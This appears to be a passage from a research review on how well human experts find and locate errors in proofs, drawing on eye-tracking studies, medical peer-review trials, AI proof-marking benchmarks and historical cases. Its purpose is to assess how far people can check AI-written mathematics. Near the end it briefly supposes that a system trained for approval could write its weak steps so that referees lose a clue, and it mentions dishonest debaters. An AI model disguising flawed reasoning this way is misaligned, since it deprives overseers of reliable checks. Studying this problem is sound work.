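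These results suggest that experts seldom object to a sound proof written in the normal way. They are weak evidence about missed errors, since a reader who accepts everything would also have agreed with the consensus. The six rejections of "the real thing" may differ from these results because of the setting. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, generally expecting more justification from the student. But Greiffenhagen found in his interviews that referees of research papers also disagree about whether a gap is substantial.

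Someone supervising an AI system can judge a false statement, such as the one about prime factors, more easily than a gap, because a single counterexample disproves it. With a gap, two competent people can point to the same line and disagree about whether it is acceptable, unless someone has told them what the author may assume.

### Line-by-line and overview reading

Mathematicians describe two ways of checking a proof. In line-by-line reading, the reader checks whether each statement follows from what came before, which often means working out a justification the author left out. In overview reading, the reader divides the proof into larger blocks and asks whether together they would prove the theorem. Overview reading could save a lot of time on a long proof if it showed which block needed a closer look.

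Several of Weber's participants said they begin with an overview, and seven of the eight did start by identifying the type of proof and checking its assumptions. One saw that an argument began with odd numbers and looked ahead to make sure it also dealt with even ones. Checking the structure was enough to reject the argument that assumes its conclusion. That argument sets out to show that n is a multiple of 3, but its second line already states that n = 3m.

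Inglis and Alcock looked at readers' eye movements for a quick initial pass through the proof and found no sign of one. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after half of their reading time, and the students after two thirds. Someone who skimmed the whole proof before reading it closely would reach the last line much sooner. After the experiment, one mathematician said that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements had shown no such scan.

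Line-by-line reading was visible in the eye movements. The mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, and the students about 53 times. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. The mathematicians spent 45 percent of their time on formulas, compared with 55 percent for the students, so they spent a larger share on the words that connect the formulas. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time.

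For the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock classified each step from one line to the next by whether it needed a justification. A new definition, for example, needs none. They then counted how often each reader went back to the previous line and forward again, which may be a sign of looking for the connection. The mathematicians did this about 15 more times at steps that needed a justification than at steps that did not, and the students did it 5 more times. The mathematicians therefore concentrated on the places where an inference could fail.

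The evidence against overview reading is weaker. The proofs were so short that a mathematician might have taken each one in whole, and eye movements show where people look, not whether they are thinking about one inference or the plan of the proof. Weber and colleagues describe the question as still under debate. It matters for long texts, where moving back and forth between neighbouring lines would not reveal a step that fails because of something two hundred pages earlier.

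Readers who go through every line also don't prove each one. Weber counted 225 times when a participant read a statement that could be judged. The participants accepted 122 statements at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. They were unsure about the remaining 77 at first and then convinced themselves, using a proper small proof 15 times, an informal argument 33 times and examples alone 19 times. Weber could not classify the other 10.

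One participant, for example, checked the claim that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even a by trying only a = 2, which gives 10. The claim is true, but one example does not prove it. Checking this way could lead a reader to accept a false statement that holds in the easiest cases, although none of the 20 mathematicians accepted the false statement about primes.

Who wrote the text can also affect how hard readers look. One of Weber's mathematicians said he usually assumes that something strange in a student's proof is nonsense, but looks deeper when the author is a mathematician. Weber and colleagues describe an experiment in which 190 mathematicians rated the persuasiveness of an argument from 0 to 100. Half were told that it came from a book by the well-known mathematician J. E. Littlewood, and their average rating was more than 17 points higher than the others'.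 The argument was not a proof, though, and the effect disappeared with actual proofs. The researchers thought this might be because those proofs were simple.

### Planted errors in longer papers

Experiments with longer texts come mainly from medical journals, where editors sent reviewers papers containing deliberate errors. The papers were reports of medical research, not proofs, and their errors concerned matters such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments or whether the results supported the conclusions. Unlike the experiments with short proofs, these trials measured how many specific errors each reader named.

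For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper reporting that the drug propranolol relieves migraine, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to all the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68 percent did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 percent of the major errors, compared with 30 percent for the 67 who asked for revision and 17 percent for the 15 who recommended acceptance. Across these three groups, reviewers found an average of about 3.4 of the 10 major errors.

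Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and introduced eight weaknesses. In 221 reports, reviewers mentioned an average of two of the eight. The trial, *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, tested whether hiding the authors' names or requiring signed reports would help. Neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses found.

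*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports the largest trial, which tested whether training helped 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, find errors. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer was due to receive three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and the averages across all groups were 2.71 for the second paper and 3.0 for the third. On the second paper, trained reviewers found about three major errors and untrained ones about two. Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight effect.

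Reviewers found some errors much more often than others. They most often reported a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject it. Medical reviewers learn to check the assignment method routinely, and detection rates for familiar errors probably overstate how well the same people would find an unfamiliar one.

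In all three trials, reviewers reported between a quarter and about a third of the major errors. They may have noticed more, since a reviewer who has found two fatal problems has little reason to list a third. Their task was also to write a general review, not to search for errors. But a paper with many errors is easier to reject than a paper with one. If a reviewer has an independent one in three chance of finding each of ten errors, the chance of finding at least one is 98 percent. For a paper with a single error, which more closely resembles a long argument with one flawed step, the chance is one in three.

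*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI models. Models inserted errors into papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference, with each error meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. This produced 713 pairs of a paper and an error. In five other runs, AI models tried to find the altered passages. GPT 5 did best, including the right passage among its top three suggestions 19 percent of the time and among its top ten 39 percent. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are out of date.

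The design scores localisation directly, unlike the experiments on proofs. Xi and colleagues expected human reviewers to check the suggested passages, but the accuracy figures are only for the models.

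## Experts marking machine-written proofs step by step

Several research teams have had experts mark machine-written mathematics, often one step at a time, to build tests for AI checkers. When several people mark the same text and each has to name a step, their answers measure how well they locate errors more directly than a referee's verdict on a whole paper does.

### The earliest wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Twelve language models, all far weaker than today's, wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had passed a proficiency test, identified the earliest wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none.

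The annotators marked only the earliest error because it is hard to say whether anything after a mistake is right. For example, one problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. In the solution, subtracting 360° correctly gives 208°. The solution then uses the false rule that cos θ always equals cos (180° − θ), when the two have opposite signs, to turn 208° into −28°. The annotators marked this step. The next step, that cos (−28°) equals cos 28°, is true but no longer leads to the right answer, which is 152.

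The models had divided their solutions unevenly, some into many fragments and some into a few dense paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues had another model divide every solution again, so that each paragraph was one complete piece of reasoning. Three annotators then marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth marked it, and if necessary a fifth, until three agreed. The team discarded about 30 percent of all solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed.

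The table shows how often the first three annotators already agreed, among the solutions that the team kept.

| Source of the problems | Average steps in a flawed solution | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
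| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

If the annotators worked independently and were equally accurate, the figures for flawed solutions imply that each had about an 87 percent chance of naming the step the team finally accepted on the easiest problems, and about a 78 percent chance on the hardest. Both estimates are too high because the table leaves out solutions on which no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators agreed on about 66 percent of the solutions the team kept, but on only about 46 percent of all the solutions they marked.

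Annotators agree more often on correct solutions because those who find no error all give the same answer, while those who find one in a nine-step solution can name any of nine steps. When annotators disagree about a flawed solution, one may have missed the flaw, or they may have placed it at different steps. The percentages do not distinguish between these cases.

The grade-school problems partly separate detecting an error from locating it. Of the 207 flawed solutions to these problems, 200 ended in a wrong answer, and the annotators had the reference answers, so they could tell that those 200 were flawed without checking the steps. Yet the first three annotators did not all agree on 69 of the 207. At most seven of those 69 had a right answer, so in at least 62, three experts could see that the answer was wrong but did not all name the same step.

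The annotators probably disagreed about where a mistake begins. Some may have been careless, but people with doctoral training should be able to follow five steps of arithmetic. A solution can misread the question in its first step without the misreading causing any harm until the third. The instructions also counted a missing justification as an error, and left annotators to judge by their own expertise how much justification a step needs. A supervisor who only has to send somebody to the right part of the argument might therefore do better than these percentages suggest.

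*ProcessBench* discarded the solutions for which experts could not settle where the flaw was, or whether there was one. Any test built on it therefore leaves out the cases that would matter most in supervising an AI system.

The collection also shows that a reader who checks only the final answer will miss more flawed arguments on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step in the grade-school set, 18.8 percent in MATH, 32.2 percent in OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent in Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems.

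### Marking every step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to judge every step. They took 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which require a proof, and had three of the best models of the time solve them, producing 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators could use the official solutions, the internet, mathematical software and, as an aid, language models.

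Even with this help, marking one solution took 90 minutes on average, or nearly ten minutes a step, and reviewing it took another 63. The slowest took up to four hours. Each solution went through four rounds, an initial marking and three reviews meant to resolve disagreements. The labels that Pandit and colleagues published come from all four rounds, so readers cannot tell from them how often the first annotator was right alone or how much the later rounds changed. The procedure does show that the team thought three further checks worthwhile for texts of about nine steps, written for problems whose solutions were already known.

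In the final labels, 780 steps are incorrect, including any step that relies on an earlier wrong step, even if its own reasoning is sound. The accuracy figures in *Hard2Verify* imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain at least one wrong step, so each flawed solution has about five on average. A reader could therefore correctly mark a later step as incorrect without finding the first error. When GPT-5 checked the solutions, it recognised 94 percent of the flawed ones as flawed but identified the first wrong step in only 63 percent.

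A proof can be flawed without containing a flawed step. For example, a proof that covers even numbers but leaves out odd ones may consist entirely of true statements. According to the instructions to annotators, when a proof omits a whole case, there is no concrete step to mark.

### Research proofs in front of referees

Olympiad problems have short solutions that many people know how to find. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses problems that came up in its contributors' own work and whose proofs nobody had published. In February 2026, the organisers released a first batch of ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and then published the solutions. They did not grade the attempts and left the judging to an informal online discussion.

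Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on feedback from experts when it judged that at least five of its attempts had probably succeeded. Informal discussion can support only a tentative judgement like this, because nobody has committed to reading every step.

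The second batch of First Proof had formal referees. Four AI systems produced 39 proofs, each at most twelve pages long, for ten new problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three of them read each proof without knowing which system had written it, so each referee judged about three proofs.

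The referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection. Some were unsure where minor revisions ended, and the editors told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error or gap without anyone checking the correction. In the end, the editors rated 5 proofs as essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions and 3 as needing major revisions, and they rejected 19.

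According to the editors' summaries of the referee reports, the referees agreed on the rating for 22 of the 39 proofs and split on two. The summaries give only a joint judgement for the other 15, so there may have been more splits. In one split, a referee called a proof in computability theory essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions because of its wording. In the other, the referees were divided between major revisions and rejection. In both cases, they agreed on whether the proof passed.

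The summaries also describe no case in which referees disagreed about which step contained the decisive flaw. On one problem in metric geometry, all three referees identified the same fault. The proof cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, but that paper contains no such theorem.

This looks like much better agreement than in *ProcessBench*, but the conditions were easier. The referees sat in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the editors told them to reach their own judgements. Their comments compare the AI proofs with the human solution and with one another. The summaries merge two or three reports into one paragraph, which may hide disagreements about where an error is. Ratings have only four values, so two referees can give the same one while objecting to different things.

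Many of the rejections also needed no search for a hidden flaw. At least nine of the 19 rejected proofs were presented as incomplete, addressed a different problem or had the wrong answer. Another had two inequalities on its first page that fail a simple test. Enlarging the problem's rectangles by a factor c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither can hold for rectangles of every size.

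A proof about a random process came closer to being a long argument with one bad step. The task was to decide whether the process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The submission was presented as a complete proof and handled the easier part correctly, but at the crucial point it cited a known result as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. All three referees recommended rejection. The editors remarked that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, which suggests that even a short list of suspect steps would not have been enough for a reader from outside the field.

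In that proof and at least five other rejected ones, the decisive step cited a source that did not support it. A referee can't detect such a flaw from the proof alone and has to know the literature or open the cited paper, much as the judge in the software library debate has to look up a version number.

### A disagreement about one gap

The referees' longest reported debate concerned a problem about matroids, abstract structures that generalise the independence of vectors. The question was whether a certain symmetry, which reverses the order in which objects contain each other, extends from a small collection of objects to a larger one. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed the problem, had written beforehand that a solver would need to guess that the answer is yes, construct the extended symmetry and verify that the construction always produces an object of the right kind. They gave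 a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60 to 70 percent chance of managing the first two parts and a 40 to 50 percent chance of managing the verification.

The AI system ProofCouncil had trouble with the verification. Its proof states, as a fact from the literature, that an equation describes a nested family of the required objects. It cites two references, but one proves this only in a special case and the other is irrelevant.

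The referees agreed that the fact this step needed was not in the literature, was probably true and would take substantial work to prove. They spent a long time on it and came up with some ideas for a proof, but they debated the rating. Major revisions were meant for a flaw in carrying out a workable strategy, and rejection for a strategy that was not clearly salvageable. A referee who expects to prove the missing fact with a few weeks' work can reasonably choose major revisions, while one who has just failed to prove it can reasonably choose rejection. The editors rejected the proof.

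The referees had therefore detected and located the flaw, and they agreed that the step was unjustified. They disagreed about how an unproved but probably true claim affects the argument around it, as Weber's eight mathematicians did when they all saw the same gap in a student's proof. People supervising an AI system might avoid this dispute by asking only whether the step is proved as written, but they would then reject many arguments that an expert could repair.

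Referees can also have trouble with steps that are sound. In a proof about twisted strips of paper, one referee found a step unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. In the computability proof, a referee noted that a passage describing the strategy was "at best misleading" but that no later step used it. Someone given only that passage might have called it false, perhaps correctly, and then wrongly concluded that the proof failed.

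Experts can rate a proof highly even when its steps are hard to check. One of the proofs that the editors rated essentially flawless had technical arguments so entangled that a referee called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". In *ProofCouncil* (2026), three outside experts judged the system's solution to an open problem new and its argument "likely correct". The substantial verification came later, while they were preparing a follow-up publication with the mathematician who had posed the problem.

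### A penalty for wrong proofs

First Proof (2026) announced that in the third batch, in October 2026, wrong proofs could now score below zero, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no good one. Correctness was scored from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct from 0.5 upwards (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that blank submissions and openly partial results scored zero, so the evaluation takes into account the effort of reading a wrong proof.

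If a perfect proof scores 1 and a worthless one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's score on average only if the proof is more likely than not to be correct. One of the five systems, Anthropic's Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and got seven right, and ProofCouncil got nine. MerLean, built by an academic team, got four, and the only system based on an open-weight model got none.

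The referees had to read 45 proofs, 22 of which fell short of the threshold. A system that withholds proofs that would fail spares referees from reading them, but the penalty does not help referees find the flaw in a proof that the system rates as correct.

The new scores show less about how far referees agreed than the old summaries did. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives separate average scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. An average of 0.5 can come from two referees who both gave 0.5, or from one who gave 1 and one who gave 0. The individual referee reports, which the organisers also published, are the better place to look for disagreement about a step.

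### Errors that survived expert review

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI, gives some reason to doubt that experts are right when they agree. Experts peer-reviewed the problems and their answers, but a second expert review suggested that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In 2026, an AI-assisted audit led to corrections in 42 percent of the problems.

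The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a correction can repair a problem's wording without changing its answer. But even if only half of the corrections concerned a real error, the rate would be about four times what the second review had suggested. The specialists who wrote and reviewed these problems knew the text was important, and they still left many faults that the audit found.

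The FrontierMath figures show that a second review by similar people can badly underestimate how many errors the first review missed, which weakens the case for treating any set of expert labels as the truth. When three annotators in *ProcessBench* all pass a solution, they may have missed the same mistake, and a percentage of agreement cannot reveal it. The FrontierMath figures do not measure how often this happens in other collections, where the texts are shorter and the reviewers had different instructions.

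The marking projects also use different definitions of a flaw. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out separate marking rules for olympiad proofs from *Hard2Verify* and for research proofs of the First Proof kind. In the olympiad proofs, omitting a necessary, non-routine argument is a substantial error even when the intended strategy is clear. In the research proofs, the same omission is minor if the text states the needed claim and a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails.

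For these reasons, the numbers cannot be averaged into one rate at which experts find a flaw. The agreement among the first three annotators in *ProcessBench* comes closest to such a rate. *Hard2Verify* mainly shows what it takes to get reliable labels, First Proof shows agreement on a verdict after some discussion, and FrontierMath gives limited evidence of what reviewers overlooked.

### Known answers and honest mistakes

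In nearly all of this work, somebody already had a correct solution. Zheng and colleagues explain that their annotators, although not asked to solve the problems, hesitated whenever they were unsure how a correct solution would go, which made their marking slower and worse. The researchers therefore began to supply reference solutions, and the agreement rates in the table come from people who had them. Supervisors of an AI system that has solved an open problem would have no reference solution, and their marking of long arguments might suffer in the same way.

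Referees who already know the answer can also reject some proofs without reading the argument. The referees of the matroid problem could reject one submission right away, partly because it tried to prove that the symmetry does not exist, and they knew that it does. If the problem had been open, they would have had to find a specific wrong step in a text with sentences they could not parse.

The mistakes in these solutions were by-products of models trying to solve a problem, not attempts to mislead a particular reader. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that the AI systems repeatedly worked out routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest step, often with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference that did not contain the result. Experienced referees learn to go straight to such passages. A system trained to win approval could learn to write out the hardest step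 as fully as the others, and referees would lose that clue. The dishonest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's trials built arguments that gave their opponents no such clue.

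## What journal referees check and what they have missed

The referee of a research paper usually has no reference solution and nobody to compare notes with. Greiffenhagen gives the fullest account of how referees work, because he collected 100 of their technical reports in addition to conducting interviews. Editors told him they normally ask for only one report on a paper's correctness, since a second referee would have to repeat the same laborious work. Especially important results get two or more referees. Leading journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result matters, and often leave the checking to someone younger.

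### How referees read a proof

Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they spend about eight to ten hours on an average paper. One said that 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing almost nothing else for six weeks. Pandit and colleagues measured a rate of nearly ten minutes a step for olympiad solutions. At that rate, ten hours would cover about 60 steps. A 30-page research paper can easily contain several times as many, so referees have to choose what to read closely.

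Many interviewees said they do not check proofs line by line. They first work out the argument's structure and separate the steps they could do themselves with known techniques from those they would have no idea how to do. They spend most of their time on the steps that are new to them. A referee who has worked on the problem may know in advance where the difficulty lies. One said he opens a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be".

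Referees also look for anything suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods or a passage where the level of detail suddenly drops. They give much less attention to whatever looks plausible. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the rest. These are self-reports, and Inglis and Alcock's eye-movement records showed that people can be wrong about how they read.

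Smaller surveys had similar results. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, report a survey to which 11 of 27 editors replied. Five thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and six thought a referee should check some of them. One of the five added that he was happy when he found a referee who checked some. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, describes the philosopher Line Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians. The mathematicians compared each intermediate result with what they already knew, and usually checked line by line only the results that surprised them.

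The author's record also affects how closely a referee reads. The number theorist Andrew Granville spent weeks refereeing a 104-page paper but did not feel he had to check every detail, because he trusted the authors' technical skill (Granville 2023, *Accepted proofs*). Greiffenhagen's interviewees said much the same, but added that they look harder when a trusted author moves into an unfamiliar field. They consider this a sensible use of scarce time, since the author is responsible for any mistake. One editor assigned 100 percent of the responsibility to the author and 85 percent to the referee.

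Referees seldom report a mistake that invalidates a result. Far more often they write that they cannot follow a step or that the author has left too much to the reader. This could mean that serious mistakes are rare in submitted papers, or that referees miss them. One interviewee withdrew a paper that *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, had already accepted, because he found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The result was true, and someone else proved it two years later.

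The number of published corrections doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Frans and Kosolosky cite a finding that mathematics journals print fewer corrections than journals in other fields, but they also describe authors who struggled to get a correction printed.

Referees who read selectively are particularly likely to miss a misused citation, which Granville calls a common source of mistakes. For example, an article may state near the beginning that all its functions have a certain property and not repeat this in each theorem. Another author may then quote one of the theorems word for word and apply it to a function without the property. A referee who looks up the theorem will find the quotation accurate, and will see the error only by reading the earlier pages or knowing the subject well enough to doubt that the theorem could hold so generally.

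### Local and global errors

The mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes between local and global errors in a paper. A local error is a step that does not follow from what came before. A global error is a fault in the argument as a whole, which a reader can notice without checking individual steps. For example, the same reasoning might also prove something known to be false.

A reader can know that a proof is wrong without finding a bad line. For example, Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If a proof of it never uses the condition that n is greater than 2, the same argument would also apply when n is 2. But 3² + 4² = 5², so the proof must be wrong.

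Such a consistency check detects a flaw without locating it. An invalid proof usually has a local error, and the counterexample may help to find it, just as substituting numbers helped to find the error in the false proof that two equals one. Finding the error this way is much harder if the proof's lines assert that some complicated object exists.

Granville and his colleague Kannan Soundararajan traced an error in this way in 2003. Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim had announced a major advance on how close together prime numbers can be. They had only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas (auxiliary results), but experts believed the lemmas because they resembled known ones. Granville and Soundararajan built on the method and found that it gave infinitely many pairs of primes at most 16 apart, which seemed too good to be true. They traced their reasoning back to a lemma that Goldston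 and Yildirim had described as stubborn, and found a counterexample to it. The lemma held in low dimensions but failed in high ones. Goldston and Yildirim later found a correct version of their argument with Janos Pintz.

### Kempe's colour swaps

In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border always differ. Eleven years passed before anyone showed that the proof was flawed.

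Every map contains a country, X, with at most five neighbours. Once the rest of the map is coloured, X can take the fourth colour if its neighbours use only three. If they use all four, Kempe freed a colour by a swap. He started at, say, a red neighbour, collected every country reachable from it through only red and green countries, and exchanged red and green throughout this chain. The colouring remains valid because every other country that borders the chain is blue or yellow.

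With four neighbours, one swap is enough and Kempe's argument is correct. The difficult case is five neighbours that use all four colours. Let the neighbours, in order around X, be A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). Kempe argued as follows.

1. If A's red–yellow chain does not reach C, swapping its colours turns A yellow, and X can be red. The same works if A's red–green chain does not reach D. Suppose, then, that the first chain reaches C and the second reaches D.
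2. The red–yellow chain from A to C forms a closed ring with X, and this ring separates B from D. B's blue–green chain cannot cross it. Swapping that chain turns B green and leaves D green.
3. The red–green chain from A to D also forms a ring with X, and this ring separates E from C. E's blue–yellow chain cannot cross it. Swapping that chain turns E yellow and leaves C yellow.
4. No neighbour of X is blue any longer, so X can be blue.

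The swaps in steps 2 and 3 are each valid alone, but they can interfere with each other. The red–yellow and red–green rings may cross at a red country, so that part of the red–green ring lies on B's side of the red–yellow ring. The swap in step 2 can then turn some of the red–green ring's green countries blue, which breaks the ring that step 3 relies on. E's blue–yellow chain can then reach C through the gap, in which case the swap in step 3 turns C blue.

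In 1890 Percy Heawood, a mathematician at Durham, published a map of 25 countries on which Kempe's method fails. The map can still be coloured with four colours, so it did not disprove the theorem. Kempe admitted the mistake and could not repair it. The valid part of his argument shows that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

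No map needs five colours, so Heawood had to expose Kempe's error by testing the method itself on a map complicated enough to make the rings cross. Someone checking only step 3 could misjudge it by using the colouring from before step 2, on which the swap does work. To see the flaw, they would have to check what step 2 had done to the ring.

### A counterexample that did not locate the error

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a paper in which they claimed to prove that algebraic structures called strict ∞-groupoids could represent every homotopy type. A homotopy type describes the features of a space that survive continuous deformation. An ∞-groupoid has objects, arrows between objects, arrows between those arrows, and so on. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the rules for combining arrows hold exactly, not just up to a further arrow.

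In October 1998, Carlos Simpson showed in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that this claim was wrong, because no strict structure can fully represent the surface of an ordinary sphere. Two arrows, a and b, that each lead from a trivial arrow back to itself can be combined one after the other or side by side, and combining either with a trivial arrow changes nothing. In a strict structure, it follows that a after b equals a beside b, which equals b after a, so the order makes no difference. On the sphere, however, moving a past b leaves a trace that topologists can measure and that a strict structure cannot record.

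Simpson showed that if two propositions in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof were true, a later corollary was false, but he did not say which step was wrong. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, he concluded that there had to be an error either in their paper or in his own. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, blames the intricacy of the subject and the lack of detail in the original paper. Simpson had to write out one proof that Kapranov and Voevodsky had left to the reader.

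Voevodsky took fifteen years to accept the refutation. In his lecture slides, *Univalent Foundations* (2014), he recalls that he and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013. Nautilus reports that he went through the details for years without getting far.

Voevodsky gave two reasons why this lasted so long: Simpson had not located the mistake, so it was unclear which of the two papers contained one, and Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians doubted the theorem and stopped using it, but nobody came forward to challenge it.

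The search for the flawed step took even longer. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that most people seemed to accept Simpson's result, but that as far as he knew it was still unclear where the mistake was. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), he explained that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated the diagrams of arrows could be. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky, the error is "probably" in the proof of Lemma 3.4.

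Hadzihasanovic identified the flawed sentence in 2020, 29 years after publication and 22 years after Simpson's counterexample. It is in the proof of Lemma 3.4, where others had already suspected an error, and begins with "Therefore there exists a sequence". According to this sentence, if two diagrams represent the same thing in the strict structure, a series of elementary changes leads from one to the other. As a counterexample, Hadzihasanovic moved a past b in two ways. In the strict structure, both movements count as doing nothing, but on the sphere it is impossible to deform one into the other.

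This counterexample rests on the same fact about the sphere as Simpson's, so Simpson's could in principle have led someone to the flawed step. But Hadzihasanovic first rebuilt much of the theory in a paper of about ninety pages. He also proved a version of the theorem in the first half of the original argument, which showed that the fatal mistake was in the second half.

### A lemma that its users did not check

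Voevodsky made another mistake in his work on motivic cohomology, which adapts methods for studying shapes to the solutions of polynomial equations. Spencer Bloch published an earlier paper in the field in 1986, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The replacement for one paragraph of Bloch's paper took 30 pages and did not become public until 1993.

Voevodsky and his collaborators avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. That paper also had a false step, in the proof of a key lemma, and the lemma itself was too strong to be true. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, and none of them noticed the mistake.

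Voevodsky writes that he discovered the mistake only in 1999–2000, when he was lecturing on the subject at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Pierre Deligne, a leading mathematician, was taking notes and checking every step. Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

Years of use had not exposed the flaw, probably because a weaker lemma was enough. The later results were sound, so they never produced a contradiction that would have sent anyone back to look. Voevodsky's own explanation was that people "hardly ever" check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct. The experience frightened him, and he turned to proof assistants.

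Those seminars had many expert readers. Andersen (2021) argues that a proof is less likely to contain a substantial error the more experts have checked it, because different experts check in different ways. This benefit is smaller when they all trust the same passage for the same reason.

### The gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in June 1993, in three lectures at Cambridge. Earlier work had shown that a counterexample would produce an elliptic curve (a certain kind of cubic equation) that lacks a property called modularity. Wiles set out to prove that every elliptic curve of the relevant kind is modular, which would rule out a counterexample.

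The proof had to show that an algebraic object describing all the candidates is no larger than one describing only the modular ones. For this, Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain group. He tried to obtain it by extending a method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach, which requires a family of elements that fit together in a precise way. His construction did not supply everything the method needed, so the proof did not establish the limit.

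Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent the summer of 1993 going through part of the manuscript with a colleague and emailed Wiles whenever he could not follow something. Wiles easily resolved most of these questions, but he could not fully answer one about the construction. Katz had not noticed the problem earlier, when he attended a whole course of lectures in which Wiles presented the argument.

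Wiles acknowledged publicly in December that the calculation was incomplete. In September 1994 he and his former student Richard Taylor found another way to complete the proof, and they published it in 1995. Finding the flawed step had taken about two months, and repairing the proof took another year.

### Why the gap in Wiles's proof surfaced so quickly

Prominence alone cannot explain the success of the referees who checked the proof of Fermat's last theorem. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so they had every reason to be thorough, but the four-colour problem was also well known, and the error in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years. Granville describes a mistake that invalidated the main result of a paper by Daniel Biss but got past the referees of *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals. Nikolai Mnev found the mistake and quietly told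 Biss and other experts, but he did not announce it more widely for four years.

The author's reputation cannot explain why referees found the gap in Wiles's proof while readers missed Voevodsky's error. Granville recalls that experts believed Wiles before seeing a manuscript because of his record and because his plan seemed feasible. Voevodsky's readers also trusted him, and he blamed that trust for their failure to check his work. A strong reputation brings a paper good referees, but it also gives them a reason to read it less closely.

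The conclusions of Kempe's and Wiles's proofs were plausible and true, so referees could not use the quickest check, which is to look for a counterexample to the theorem. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false, so Simpson could refute it with a counterexample without finding the mistake in the proof. But the counterexample did not persuade Voevodsky, and some other mathematicians also remained unconvinced for some time.

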